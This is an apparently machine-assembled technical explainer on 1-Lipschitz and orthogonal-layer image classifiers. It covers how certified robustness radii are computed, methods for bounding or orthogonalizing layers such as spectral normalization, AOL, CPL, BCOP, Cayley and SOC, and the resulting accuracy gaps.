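# The accuracy gap of 1-Lipschitz and orthogonal-layer networks on image classification

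## What is a 1-Lipschitz network, and what does it guarantee?

A 1-Lipschitz network is a neural network whose output never changes by more than its input does. For any two images, the network's lists of class scores are no further apart than the images themselves.

Researchers build 1-Lipschitz image classifiers to defend against adversarial examples: images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to assign the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Many defences followed, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), recounts how often they withstood known attacks and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. A 1-Lipschitz network's robustness can be proved. Simple arithmetic on the scores from a single pass through the network gives a distance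 within which no alteration to the image can change the predicted class. Other ways to obtain a guarantee take more computation. Complete verification of an ordinary network is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

1-Lipschitz networks classify fewer unaltered images correctly than unconstrained networks, whose training puts no limit on their sensitivity. Stability and accuracy conflict to some extent, since a network that gives every image the same scores is perfectly stable but useless. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derived the guarantee in the form now in general use. Its training method penalises sensitivity without strictly capping it, and the paper describes this as an interpolation between an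 ordinary, highly expressive function and a constant one. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network classified 98.3% of the test images correctly. The paper's method classified 96.4% correctly and guaranteed a distance of more than 0.029 for over half of the images. Altering some layers to push the guaranteed distance above 0.08 reduced accuracy to 86%. It is much less clear how much of such a loss is unavoidable and how much comes from the way people currently build and train these networks.

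### Stretching, length and margin

To measure the distance between two images, write each colour value as a number between 0 and 1, take the differences, square them, add them up and take the square root. This is the Euclidean norm of the difference, written ‖x − y‖. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs. In other words, it is the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. A 1-Lipschitz network has a constant of at most 1 by construction, whatever values training gives to its weights.

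Most of the computation in an image classifier happens in linear layers (including convolutions), which multiply their input by a matrix W and add a fixed offset. The offset shifts all outputs equally, so it doesn't change the distances between them. The matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm ‖W‖, equals the layer's Lipschitz constant.

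A square matrix Q is orthogonal when QᵀQ = I, or equivalently when all its singular values are 1. Such a matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. Layers often have different numbers of inputs and outputs, and Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, describe which lengths can be preserved in that case. A matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs can still preserve the length of every input. A matrix with fewer outputs cannot, because it must map some nonzero inputs to zero, but its transpose can still preserve the length of gradients during backpropagation. The term "orthogonal layer" covers all of these cases.

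The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the network classifies the image correctly.

### The certificate

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L, and someone adds a perturbation ε to the image. The whole list of scores then moves by a distance of at most L‖ε‖. Let a be the change in the correct class's score and b the change in the score of some rival. Both changes are components of the same movement, so

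a² + b² ≤ L²‖ε‖².

The lead over that rival shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. Under the constraint above, this sum is largest when the two changes are equal in size, with the correct score falling by L‖ε‖/√2 and the rival's rising by the same amount. Together they take √2 · L‖ε‖ off the lead. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as ‖ε‖ stays below

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

The factor is √2 rather than 2 because the Lipschitz constant limits the length of the change in the whole list of scores. If each score could separately change by L‖ε‖, the lead could shrink by 2L‖ε‖. But when one score falls by the full L‖ε‖, no other score can rise.

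If a network with L = 1 gives the correct class a score of 2.1 and the runner-up 1.6, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or 0.354. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the other by 0.25, so they tie at 1.85. Certifying a radius of 36/255, about 0.141, requires a margin of 0.20 by the same formula.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a finer version that uses the last layer's weights. Each class has its own row of weights in that layer, and the lead over a rival class can shrink no faster than the earlier layers' constant times the distance between the two classes' rows. This bound replaces √2 · L, and the resulting radius is never smaller than the simple formula's when L is the product of the layers' constants. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit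 Annealing Loss*, certify their networks with a last-layer bound of this kind.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

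The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network classifies a cat as a dog, the same calculation, with dog as the top-scoring class, proves that it will classify every nearby image as a dog too. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test image only if the network classifies it correctly and certifies it at the stated radius.

### How small the usual radii are

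Papers on 1-Lipschitz networks nearly always report results at the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The denominator is 255 because images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also reports results at radius 1, which is customary in work on randomized smoothing.

A perturbation of these sizes changes each value in an image very little if it is spread evenly, because Euclidean distance adds up over thousands of values. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. A perturbation of length 36/255 therefore changes each value by 36/√3072, or about 0.65 of one level, the smallest step the file format can store. An ImageNet photograph at 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a perturbation of length 1 changes each by only 0.66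 of a level.

| Images | Radius | Margin needed if L = 1 | Even change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 32 × 32 | 36/255 | 0.20 | 0.65 levels |
| CIFAR, 32 × 32 | 72/255 | 0.40 | 1.30 levels |
| CIFAR, 32 × 32 | 108/255 | 0.60 | 1.95 levels |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 36/255 | 0.20 | 0.09 levels |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.66 levels |

An attacker can distribute a change of size 36/255 in any way, such as moving one colour value by 36 levels or 1,296 values by one level each, and the certificate covers every such choice. Still, no person would hesitate over the class of an image after a change of this size, so a network that loses a large part of its accuracy to certify 36/255 does so for a guarantee that human vision meets easily.

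### From single layers to the whole network

The certificate needs a value of L that the true constant provably does not exceed. Computing the true constant is out of the question for networks of any size: Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved the task NP-hard even for two linear layers with a ReLU between them (ReLU is the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero). A bound, however, is easy. If one function stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two in sequence stretch them by at most L₁ · L₂. ReLU and most other activations have a constant of 1, so for a plain stack of K linear layers

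L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Szegedy and colleagues used this product bound in 2013 and pointed out that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

For ordinary networks, the bound is almost meaningless. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a bound of 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, while the largest stretching factor among the sampled inputs was 0.048. Sampling can miss the worst case, so the second figure is surely too low, but hardly by fourteen orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet. To check whether the measured value was far too low, they took a smaller relative of that network,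 blended the thousand images with the largest stretching factors, and measured again. The stretching factor less than doubled, so the true value near real images is probably close to the measured one.

Much of this looseness comes from misalignment between layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, yet together they leave every input unchanged. Ten such pairs have a bound of about a million and a true Lipschitz constant of 1. Scaman and Virmaux showed that the bound is exact only if each layer's most stretched output, after passing through the activation, lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case with random directions and one dominant singular value per layer, they calculated that each activation layer multiplies the overestimate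 by about π.

Orthogonal layers avoid the problem because they have no favoured direction to misalign. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound and the true value are both 1. Capping each spectral norm at 1 keeps the bound valid but doesn't guarantee that it is tight. If each of ten layers shrinks changes in the direction that matters to 0.8 of their length, the network responds at about a tenth of the permitted rate, and its margins shrink with it. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, treat the loss of gradient length as the main obstacle to building these networks out of 1-Lipschitz parts, and design each layer to preserve that length. The activations must also preserve length, which ReLU does not. Hu and colleagues say the bound "can be tight" when all the weights are orthogonal or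 nearly so, but it need not be. Trockman and Kolter searched for the steepest response of a network with orthogonal convolutions and found about 0.74 against a bound of 1.

Training can also tighten the bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the bound for a small ordinary network was 39.9 times too large. When they trained the same architecture with the bound built into the loss, the bound was only 1.42 times too large, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

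This guarantee is proved for real numbers, but computers use rounded ones. Rounding is mostly harmless. Trockman and Kolter, for example, found that their layers kept lengths to within one part in 100,000. Power iteration, the usual method for estimating a spectral norm, is more of a concern because it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Separately, Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one certification method. That code certified 98.42% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, even though attacks within that radius could fool the model.

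### Three gaps

"The accuracy gap" can mean several things, as one of Trockman and Kolter's CIFAR-10 networks shows. Averaged over five training runs, its clean accuracy, on unaltered test images, is 75.33%. Its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 59.16%. Its attacked accuracy is 65.13%, which is the share of images it still classifies correctly when AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, perturbs them within the same radius.

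The 6-point gap between certified and attacked accuracy consists of images for which the proof cannot guarantee robustness but the attacks also fail to change the prediction. The true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two figures, and either a tighter bound or a better attack would narrow the range. The range is wide enough to change rankings. Another network, whose convolutions have bounded norms but are not orthogonal, reached 66.10% under attack and 57.50% certified, so it looks better under attack but worse on certified accuracy.

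Certified accuracy is 16 points lower than clean accuracy because the network classifies some images correctly but with a margin under 0.20. AutoAttack changed the predictions on 10 points' worth of these images, so at least 10 points of the gap are real fragility and at most 6 are due to looseness in the proof. The gap is zero at radius zero and widens as the radius grows.

The gap in clean accuracy between a 1-Lipschitz network and an unconstrained one is measured without any perturbation, and it is the hardest of the three to explain. The 1-Lipschitz constraint alone need not cause this gap. Dividing all the scores of an unconstrained network by a finite Lipschitz bound L makes the network 1-Lipschitz and keeps the ranking of the classes the same for every image, so clean accuracy doesn't change. But the division also shrinks the margins by a factor of L, which for ResNet50 would leave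 certified radii too small to matter. Clean accuracy starts to fall only when the network must also produce margins of a useful size.

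## How is a layer's norm bounded without making it orthogonal?

Scaling an ordinary network down after training leaves its margins too small to certify anything useful, so researchers limit each layer's spectral norm throughout training, which lets the weights adapt. One option is to make every layer orthogonal, but this is difficult for convolutions. The simpler methods in this section keep the largest singular value at or near 1 and let the others be smaller, which can shrink the network's margins.

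### The Parseval penalty

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pushed every singular value towards 1 without forcing it to get there. They started from a penalty on each weight matrix,

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal. After each ordinary training update, they took one small step to reduce it:

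W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step changes each singular value σ to σ(1 + β(1 − σ²)), so values below 1 grow and values a little above 1 shrink. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = ½ it is exactly one step of Björck orthogonalization, a 1971 algorithm for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Four such steps raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

On CIFAR images, Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003, at which the same singular value needs about 4,200 updates to reach 0.9, or eleven passes through the training set, even if the classification loss doesn't change it. The singular values they measured clustered tightly around 1, but one can still end up slightly above 1. They also left the last layer to ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights without capping them. A Parseval network therefore has no certificate, and they tested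 theirs with a single-step attack instead.

Many image classifiers contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. Parseval networks therefore replace the sum with a weighted average, whose constant is at most 1.

### Spectral normalization

Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm makes its largest singular value exactly 1 and scales the others by the same factor. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this to stabilize the training of image generators, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. They normalized the second network's weight matrices at every training update.

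Computing all the singular values at every update would be slow, so they estimated the largest by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector u.
2. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length 1. Call the result v.
3. Compute Wv and scale it to length 1. This is the new u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take uᵀWv as the estimate of ‖W‖.

Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The direction with the largest value soon dominates, unless the second-largest value is nearly as large, which makes convergence slow.

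The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 0) has spectral norm 3.7025. Starting from u = (0, 1), one round of power iteration gives an estimate of 3.606, and a second gives 3.7024. Weights change little from one update to the next, so Miyato and colleagues kept u between updates and ran only one round per update. Most of the norms they measured stayed within 0.05 of 1, although two convolutions were off by more than 0.1 early in training.

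### A kernel's norm is not the convolution's norm

A convolution stores its weights in a kernel, an array with one small filter for each pair of input and output channels. Miyato and colleagues reshaped this array into a matrix with one row per output channel and normalized it. But a convolution applies its kernel to overlapping patches across the whole image, so each input value contributes to several outputs. The matrix that maps the whole input image to the whole output image is much larger and has a different norm.

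A convolution can have a larger norm than its reshaped kernel, as two single-channel 3 × 3 kernels show. The first has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. Reshaped into a row, it has norm 1, and the convolution also has norm 1 because it returns its input unchanged. The second has ⅓ in all nine places. Its reshaped norm is also 1, since the nine squared entries are 1/9 each and add up to 1. But on an image of uniform brightness, the convolution adds nine equal values and divides by 3, which triples the brightness everywhere except at the border. Ten such layers could stretch distances almost 59,000 times, even though their normalized kernels all have norm 1.

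A footnote in Miyato and colleagues' paper describes the discrepancy as a predefined factor, but the factor differs between these two kernels even though they are the same size. This may not matter for stabilizing an image generator, but a certificate needs the true norm or an upper bound on it. Cisse and colleagues allowed for the worst case by dividing by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel, which is 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel. This is safe as long as the kernel matrix has norm at most 1, but it makes the first kernel three times weaker than necessary.

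Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, compared the two norms for randomly chosen single filters and found them very different every time. They instead ran power iteration on the convolution itself, using the convolution in place of W and the transposed convolution, which backpropagation already uses, in place of Wᵀ. This accounts for padding and stride automatically, and each round takes about as much computation as passing one image forwards and backwards through the layer. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) contains the same procedure.

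### Rescaling each column

Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by one number, so a column that is short compared with the others stays short. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale each column separately. Their method, AOL, starts from an unrestricted matrix P and uses W = PD as the layer's weights, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

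Dᵢᵢ = 1/√rᵢ,  rᵢ = Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ,

or zero if rᵢ is zero. The entries of PᵀP are the inner products between the columns of P, so rᵢ is the squared length of column i plus its overlaps with all the other columns.

The proof that PD has spectral norm at most 1 takes a few lines. Write M = PᵀP, take any vector v, and let w = Dv. Then

‖PDv‖² = wᵀMw ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| |wᵢ| |wⱼ| ≤ Σᵢⱼ ½|Mᵢⱼ| (wᵢ² + wⱼ²) = Σᵢ rᵢwᵢ² ≤ ‖v‖².

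The second inequality holds because 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any real numbers a and b. The next equality uses the symmetry of M, and the last step holds because rᵢwᵢ² is either vᵢ² or zero.

For the matrix P above, PᵀP has rows (13, 3) and (3, 1). These rows sum to 16 and 4, so AOL divides the first column of P by √16 = 4 and the second by √4 = 2.

| Matrix | Rows | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 1), (2, 0) | 3.70 and 0.54 |
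| After spectral normalization | (0.81, 0.27), (0.54, 0) | 1 and 0.15 |
| After AOL | (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0) | 1 and 0.25 |

Both methods bring the larger singular value to 1, but the smaller one is 1.7 times as large under AOL as under the other method. If the columns were perpendicular, AOL would make both values 1, because it scales each column to length 1 when the columns don't overlap.

AOL's bound is exact for every nonzero 2 × 2 matrix but can be loose for larger ones. For example, three columns of length 1 that point 120° apart in a plane have pairwise inner products of −½. AOL adds up the absolute values of these products, which doesn't account for their partial cancellation. It therefore reduces the largest singular value to 0.87, while spectral normalization would set it to 1.

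This looseness makes training favour nearly perpendicular columns, because overlapping columns lead to a smaller W, smaller scores and a larger loss. Prach and Lampert checked this in a trained 3 × 3 convolution by computing WᵀW for the full convolution matrix. Of the entries they examined, most on the diagonal were close to 1 and most off the diagonal were very close to 0.

For convolutions, AOL computes one scaling factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself and adding up the absolute values of the result. The amount of computation depends on the kernel size, not the image size. The kernel whose entries are all ⅓ gets a factor of ⅓, exactly the factor needed to bring its norm down to 1. After training, the factors can be multiplied into the weights, so classifying an image takes no longer than with an ordinary convolution.

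### Layers with the shortcut built in

AOL and spectral normalization change the weights and leave the activation alone. Meunier and colleagues' convex potential layer (CPL) combines the weights, the activation and a shortcut in one formula, which Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, write as

CPL(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here σ is ReLU or any other activation that never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If W has a single row and σ is ReLU, the layer reflects points on one side of a flat boundary across it and leaves the rest where they are, like folding a sheet of paper. Folding can bring two points closer together but never moves them farther apart.

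The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), by Araujo and colleagues, replaces the single factor 1/‖W‖² with one factor for each row of W:

SLL(x) = x − 2WᵀQ⁻²D²σ(Wx + b).

Q is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that the network learns, and D comes from applying the AOL formula to WᵀQ⁻¹.

One proof covers both layers. Each has the form x − 2WᵀTσ(Wx + b), where T is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries and WᵀT^½ has norm at most 1. For CPL this is immediate, and for SLL it is what AOL guarantees. Take two inputs that differ by δ, and let s be the difference between the activation's outputs. Since σ never decreases and never stretches, each sᵢ has the same sign as (Wδ)ᵢ, or is zero, and is no larger in size, so sᵢ² ≤ sᵢ(Wδ)ᵢ. Multiplying by Tᵢᵢ and adding up gives sᵀTs ≤ sᵀTWδ. The squared distance between the layer's two outputs is

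‖δ − 2WᵀTs‖² = ‖δ‖² − 4sᵀTWδ + 4‖WᵀTs‖².

The last term is at most 4sᵀTs because WᵀT^½ has norm at most 1, and 4sᵀTs is at most 4sᵀTWδ. The last two terms therefore sum to at most zero, so the outputs are no further apart than the inputs.

These layers pass the input through the shortcut without scaling it down, whereas a Parseval network shrinks it. But each layer needs two convolutions, one with W and one with Wᵀ, during both training and inference.

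Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer also includes the activation but has no shortcut. Apart from scaling factors, it computes Aᵀσ(Bx + b), where σ is the activation. A and B both come from a single Cayley transform, a formula that produces orthogonal matrices, and satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. This limits the two matrices jointly, so where one has a singular value near 1, the other must have one near 0.

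### What a cap does to clean accuracy

Capping each layer's norm improves accuracy when researchers choose the cap for accuracy alone. Gouk and colleagues checked each layer's norm after every update and, if it exceeded a cap λ, scaled the weights down so that the norm equalled λ. They chose λ using held-out images. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. VGG19 is a plain 19-layer network, and batch normalization rescales each channel using statistics of the training images.

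| Network | Images | No cap | Tuned cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 88.39% | 88.98% |
| VGG19 with batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 90.45% | 93.25% |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 95.33% | 95.64% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 56.14% | 57.51% |
| VGG19 with batch normalization | CIFAR-100 | 64.17% | 70.19% |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-100 | 78.30% | 78.98% |

These caps are far too loose for certification. Gouk and colleagues used λ = 4 for VGG19 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, and the network already underfitted at λ = 2. Nineteen layers with a norm of 4 give a product bound of about 270 billion on the network's Lipschitz constant.

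The hidden layers of Parseval networks had norms much closer to 1. Cisse and colleagues report 96.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.63% for the ordinary network, and 80.72% against 79.70% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on house numbers was slightly lower, at 98.13% against 98.38%. But the last layer's norm had no cap, so that layer could enlarge the scores, and the network never had to produce large margins with an overall Lipschitz constant of 1.

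Capping every layer's norm at 1 makes fitting harder. Gouk and colleagues trained small networks on points from the curve sin(x) + ⅕cos(19x). With the cap λ set to 1, the networks failed to fit even the slow sine wave, although sine is itself 1-Lipschitz. Gouk and colleagues suspected that the training process was at fault, since the constraint doesn't rule out a good fit to the sine.

On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's AOL networks reached 69.8% to 71.6% clean accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a simple unconstrained convolutional network. Much of this difference came from the margin in their loss. With a margin one-sixteenth as large, the smallest AOL network reached 79.8%, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 dropped from about 62% to 45%. The constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the remaining 3.6-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the constraint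 alone.

### When the bound is too low

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, because uᵀWv is at most ‖W‖ for any unit vectors u and v. Gouk and colleagues used one round per training update. When they later ran the iteration to convergence, they found that some layers exceeded the cap of 4.

Small errors in the estimated norms multiply with depth. If ten layers each have a true norm of 1.05 and the certificate assumes 1, it can overstate every certified radius by 63%. CPL is even more sensitive to these errors because it divides by the square of the estimated norm. If the estimate is 5% too low, a spectrally normalized layer can stretch distances by 5%, while a CPL layer can stretch them by 22% where all its ReLUs are active. AOL and SLL don't have this problem because their formulas involve no iteration.

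Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above. They start with G₁ = W and repeatedly compute Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest pulls further ahead of the rest. The bound after t − 1 steps is

‖Gₜ‖_F^(2^(1−t)) = (σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t).

The sum includes the term for the largest singular value σ₁, and no other term is negative, so the bound is never below σ₁. For the matrix P, the first two bounds are 3.742 and 3.7029, just above the true value of 3.7025. In Delattre and colleagues' comparison, Gram iteration reached the limits of numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal, but with 512 equal values it is only 0.15% too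 high at t = 12. Overestimating σ₁ makes certified radii slightly too small, which is safe.

Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, which would be impractical for the full matrix of a convolution. If the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The largest norm among these matrices is the norm of the convolution. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, which makes the split inexact. The norm of the wrap-around convolution on a larger image is still a valid upper bound, because zero padding gives the same result as surrounding the image with enough zeros, applying the wrap-around convolution and cropping. Neither adding zeros nor cropping increases distances.

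A correct formula can still have a faulty implementation. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report three exploitable flaws in the code of GloRo, a method by Leino and colleagues that estimates Lipschitz constants during training and uses them to certify predictions. These flaws are separate from the underestimate from power iteration.

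The first was a bug that made the computed Lipschitz constant far too small when some weights were small. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the product of the norms essentially the same. The code then certified 98.42% of the test images at radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of those roughly 9,840 images.

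The second flaw was that the code certified a prediction at every radius if all its class scores were equal, even though the margin is then zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an image with such scores, and Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The third flaw was that rounding could make the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero for very small weights, which makes the certified radius infinite.

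Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws to the developers and wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and computes the norms once, after training, using a slower method that never underestimates them. The proof does not cover the network's own rounding errors, and the certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks but not convolutional ones.

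## How is a convolution made exactly orthogonal?

A fully connected layer is orthogonal when its weight matrix is, and standard algorithms produce such matrices. Reshaping a convolution's kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and making that matrix orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal.

The earlier 3 × 3 kernel with ⅓ in all nine places has a reshaped matrix that is as orthogonal as a single row can be, but the convolution triples some images and erases others, such as stripes that repeat every three pixels and average to zero. If a convolution has as many output as input channels and wraps around at the edges, it is orthogonal exactly when every filter has length 1 and is perpendicular to every other filter and to all shifted copies of every filter, including its own. An orthogonal reshaped matrix guarantees this only for the unshifted filters.

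Trockman and Kolter describe reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO), which reshapes the convolution kernel into a matrix, makes that matrix orthogonal, and caps the convolution's singular values at 1. The resulting layer is 1-Lipschitz, but it generally shrinks some inputs.

### Building the kernel from small pieces

Applying two orthogonal convolutions in sequence is equivalent to applying a single orthogonal convolution. Li and colleagues' 2019 method, block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), uses this fact to build a large kernel from very small ones.

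The smallest piece is a 1 × 1 convolution, which multiplies the list of channel values at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix M. The next piece is 1 × 2. For c channels, take a matrix U with c rows and c/2 perpendicular columns of length 1, and let N = UUᵀ. Then N projects a pixel's channel values onto one half of the channel space, and I − N projects them onto the perpendicular half. The output at pixel i combines one half from that pixel with the other half from its neighbour:

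yᵢ = N xᵢ + (I − N) xᵢ₊₁.

The two parts of yᵢ are perpendicular, so ‖yᵢ‖² = ‖N xᵢ‖² + ‖(I − N) xᵢ₊₁‖². The sum over a row that wraps around includes both parts of every pixel once, so the row's norm stays the same. For instance, with two channels and U = (1, 1)/√2, the piece leaves the average of the two channels in place and shifts their difference by one pixel.

A 2 × 1 piece does the same vertically. BCOP then merges the pieces into one k × k kernel:

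K = (Pₖ₋₁ ⊛ Qₖ₋₁) ⊛ … ⊛ (P₁ ⊛ Q₁) ⊛ M.

Each P is a kernel two pixels long in one direction, and each Q is a kernel two pixels long in the other. B ⊛ A is the single kernel equivalent to applying A and then B. Merging kernels of widths a and b gives a kernel of width a + b − 1, so a 3 × 3 kernel takes two pairs of P and Q and one 1 × 1 kernel.

BCOP makes the small matrices orthogonal with Björck's iteration. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of channels but doesn't depend on the image size. BCOP produces an ordinary kernel, which the network can store after training, but it requires at least two channels and cannot produce every orthogonal convolution of a given kernel size.

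### The Cayley transform, one frequency at a time

Trockman and Kolter start from a formula for matrices. A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A, and any square matrix B gives one through A = B − Bᵀ. The Cayley transform turns it into an orthogonal matrix:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

I + A is always invertible because the eigenvalues of A are purely imaginary, so those of I + A cannot be zero. Q is orthogonal because Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and the four factors in QᵀQ commute and cancel to the identity.

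Applying this directly to a convolution would mean inverting an enormous matrix. With 64 channels and 32 × 32 pixels, it would have 65,536 rows. The Fourier transform splits it into 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, one per frequency. The layer then works as follows:

1. Pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image, and take the Fourier transform of both.
2. At each frequency, form A = W − W\*, where W is that frequency's matrix and W\* is its conjugate transpose.
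3. Apply the Cayley transform to A, and multiply the image's channel values at that frequency by the result.
4. Transform back.

With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform preserves length, so the whole layer does too. The output is always real, even though the intermediate numbers are complex.

A ring of three pixels with one channel makes a small example. Let the weight kernel take one third of the pixel to the right, so that A produces (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)/3. A uniform signal gives zero, and the Cayley transform turns this zero into a factor of 1. At the other two frequencies, A multiplies by i/√3 or −i/√3, which becomes a complex factor of length 1 that shifts the phase by 60°. Transforming back gives

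yᵢ = (2xᵢ + 2xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁)/3.

The input (1, 0, 0) becomes (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), and the squares of these values add up to 1.

On larger images, the inverse spreads a small kernel over the whole image. The layer is therefore applied in the Fourier domain, which requires Fourier transforms at test time as well as during training. Inverting one matrix per frequency takes the most computation during training. Trockman and Kolter found that their layer took between half and four times as long as BCOP, depending on the architecture.

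The Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, so it excludes reflections and half-turns. It also requires an invertible operation, which rules out a stride of 2, where the layer computes outputs only at every second position in each direction. Trockman and Kolter emulate strides by rearranging each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels before the convolution.

### Other formulas: SOC, LOT and BRO

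Other methods replace the Cayley transform with a different map from free weights to orthogonal matrices. The table shows four such maps applied to the matrix P with rows (3, 1) and (2, 0) from the previous section. The matrix A = P − Pᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

| Method | Formula | Rows of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | (0, 1), (−1, 0) |
| SOC | exp(A) | (0.54, −0.84), (0.84, 0.54) |
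| LOT, with V = P | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) |
| BRO, with V = first column of P | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | (−0.38, −0.92), (−0.92, 0.38) |

Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the matrix exponential, which is orthogonal whenever A is skew-symmetric. It needs no Fourier transform, because the exponential is a series of repeated convolutions. Writing ⋆ for convolution, the output is

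x + A ⋆ x + (A ⋆ A ⋆ x)/2! + (A ⋆ A ⋆ A ⋆ x)/3! + …

Each term of the exponential series requires another convolution, during both training and testing, so implementations must truncate the series. For the matrix A in the table, stopping after the A² term gives a matrix that stretches every input by 12%. Stopping after A⁵ reduces this to 0.09%. Lai and colleagues cite Béthune and colleagues, who noted that truncation can push the Lipschitz constant of SOC layers above 1. Like the Cayley transform, the exponential produces rotations but no reflections.

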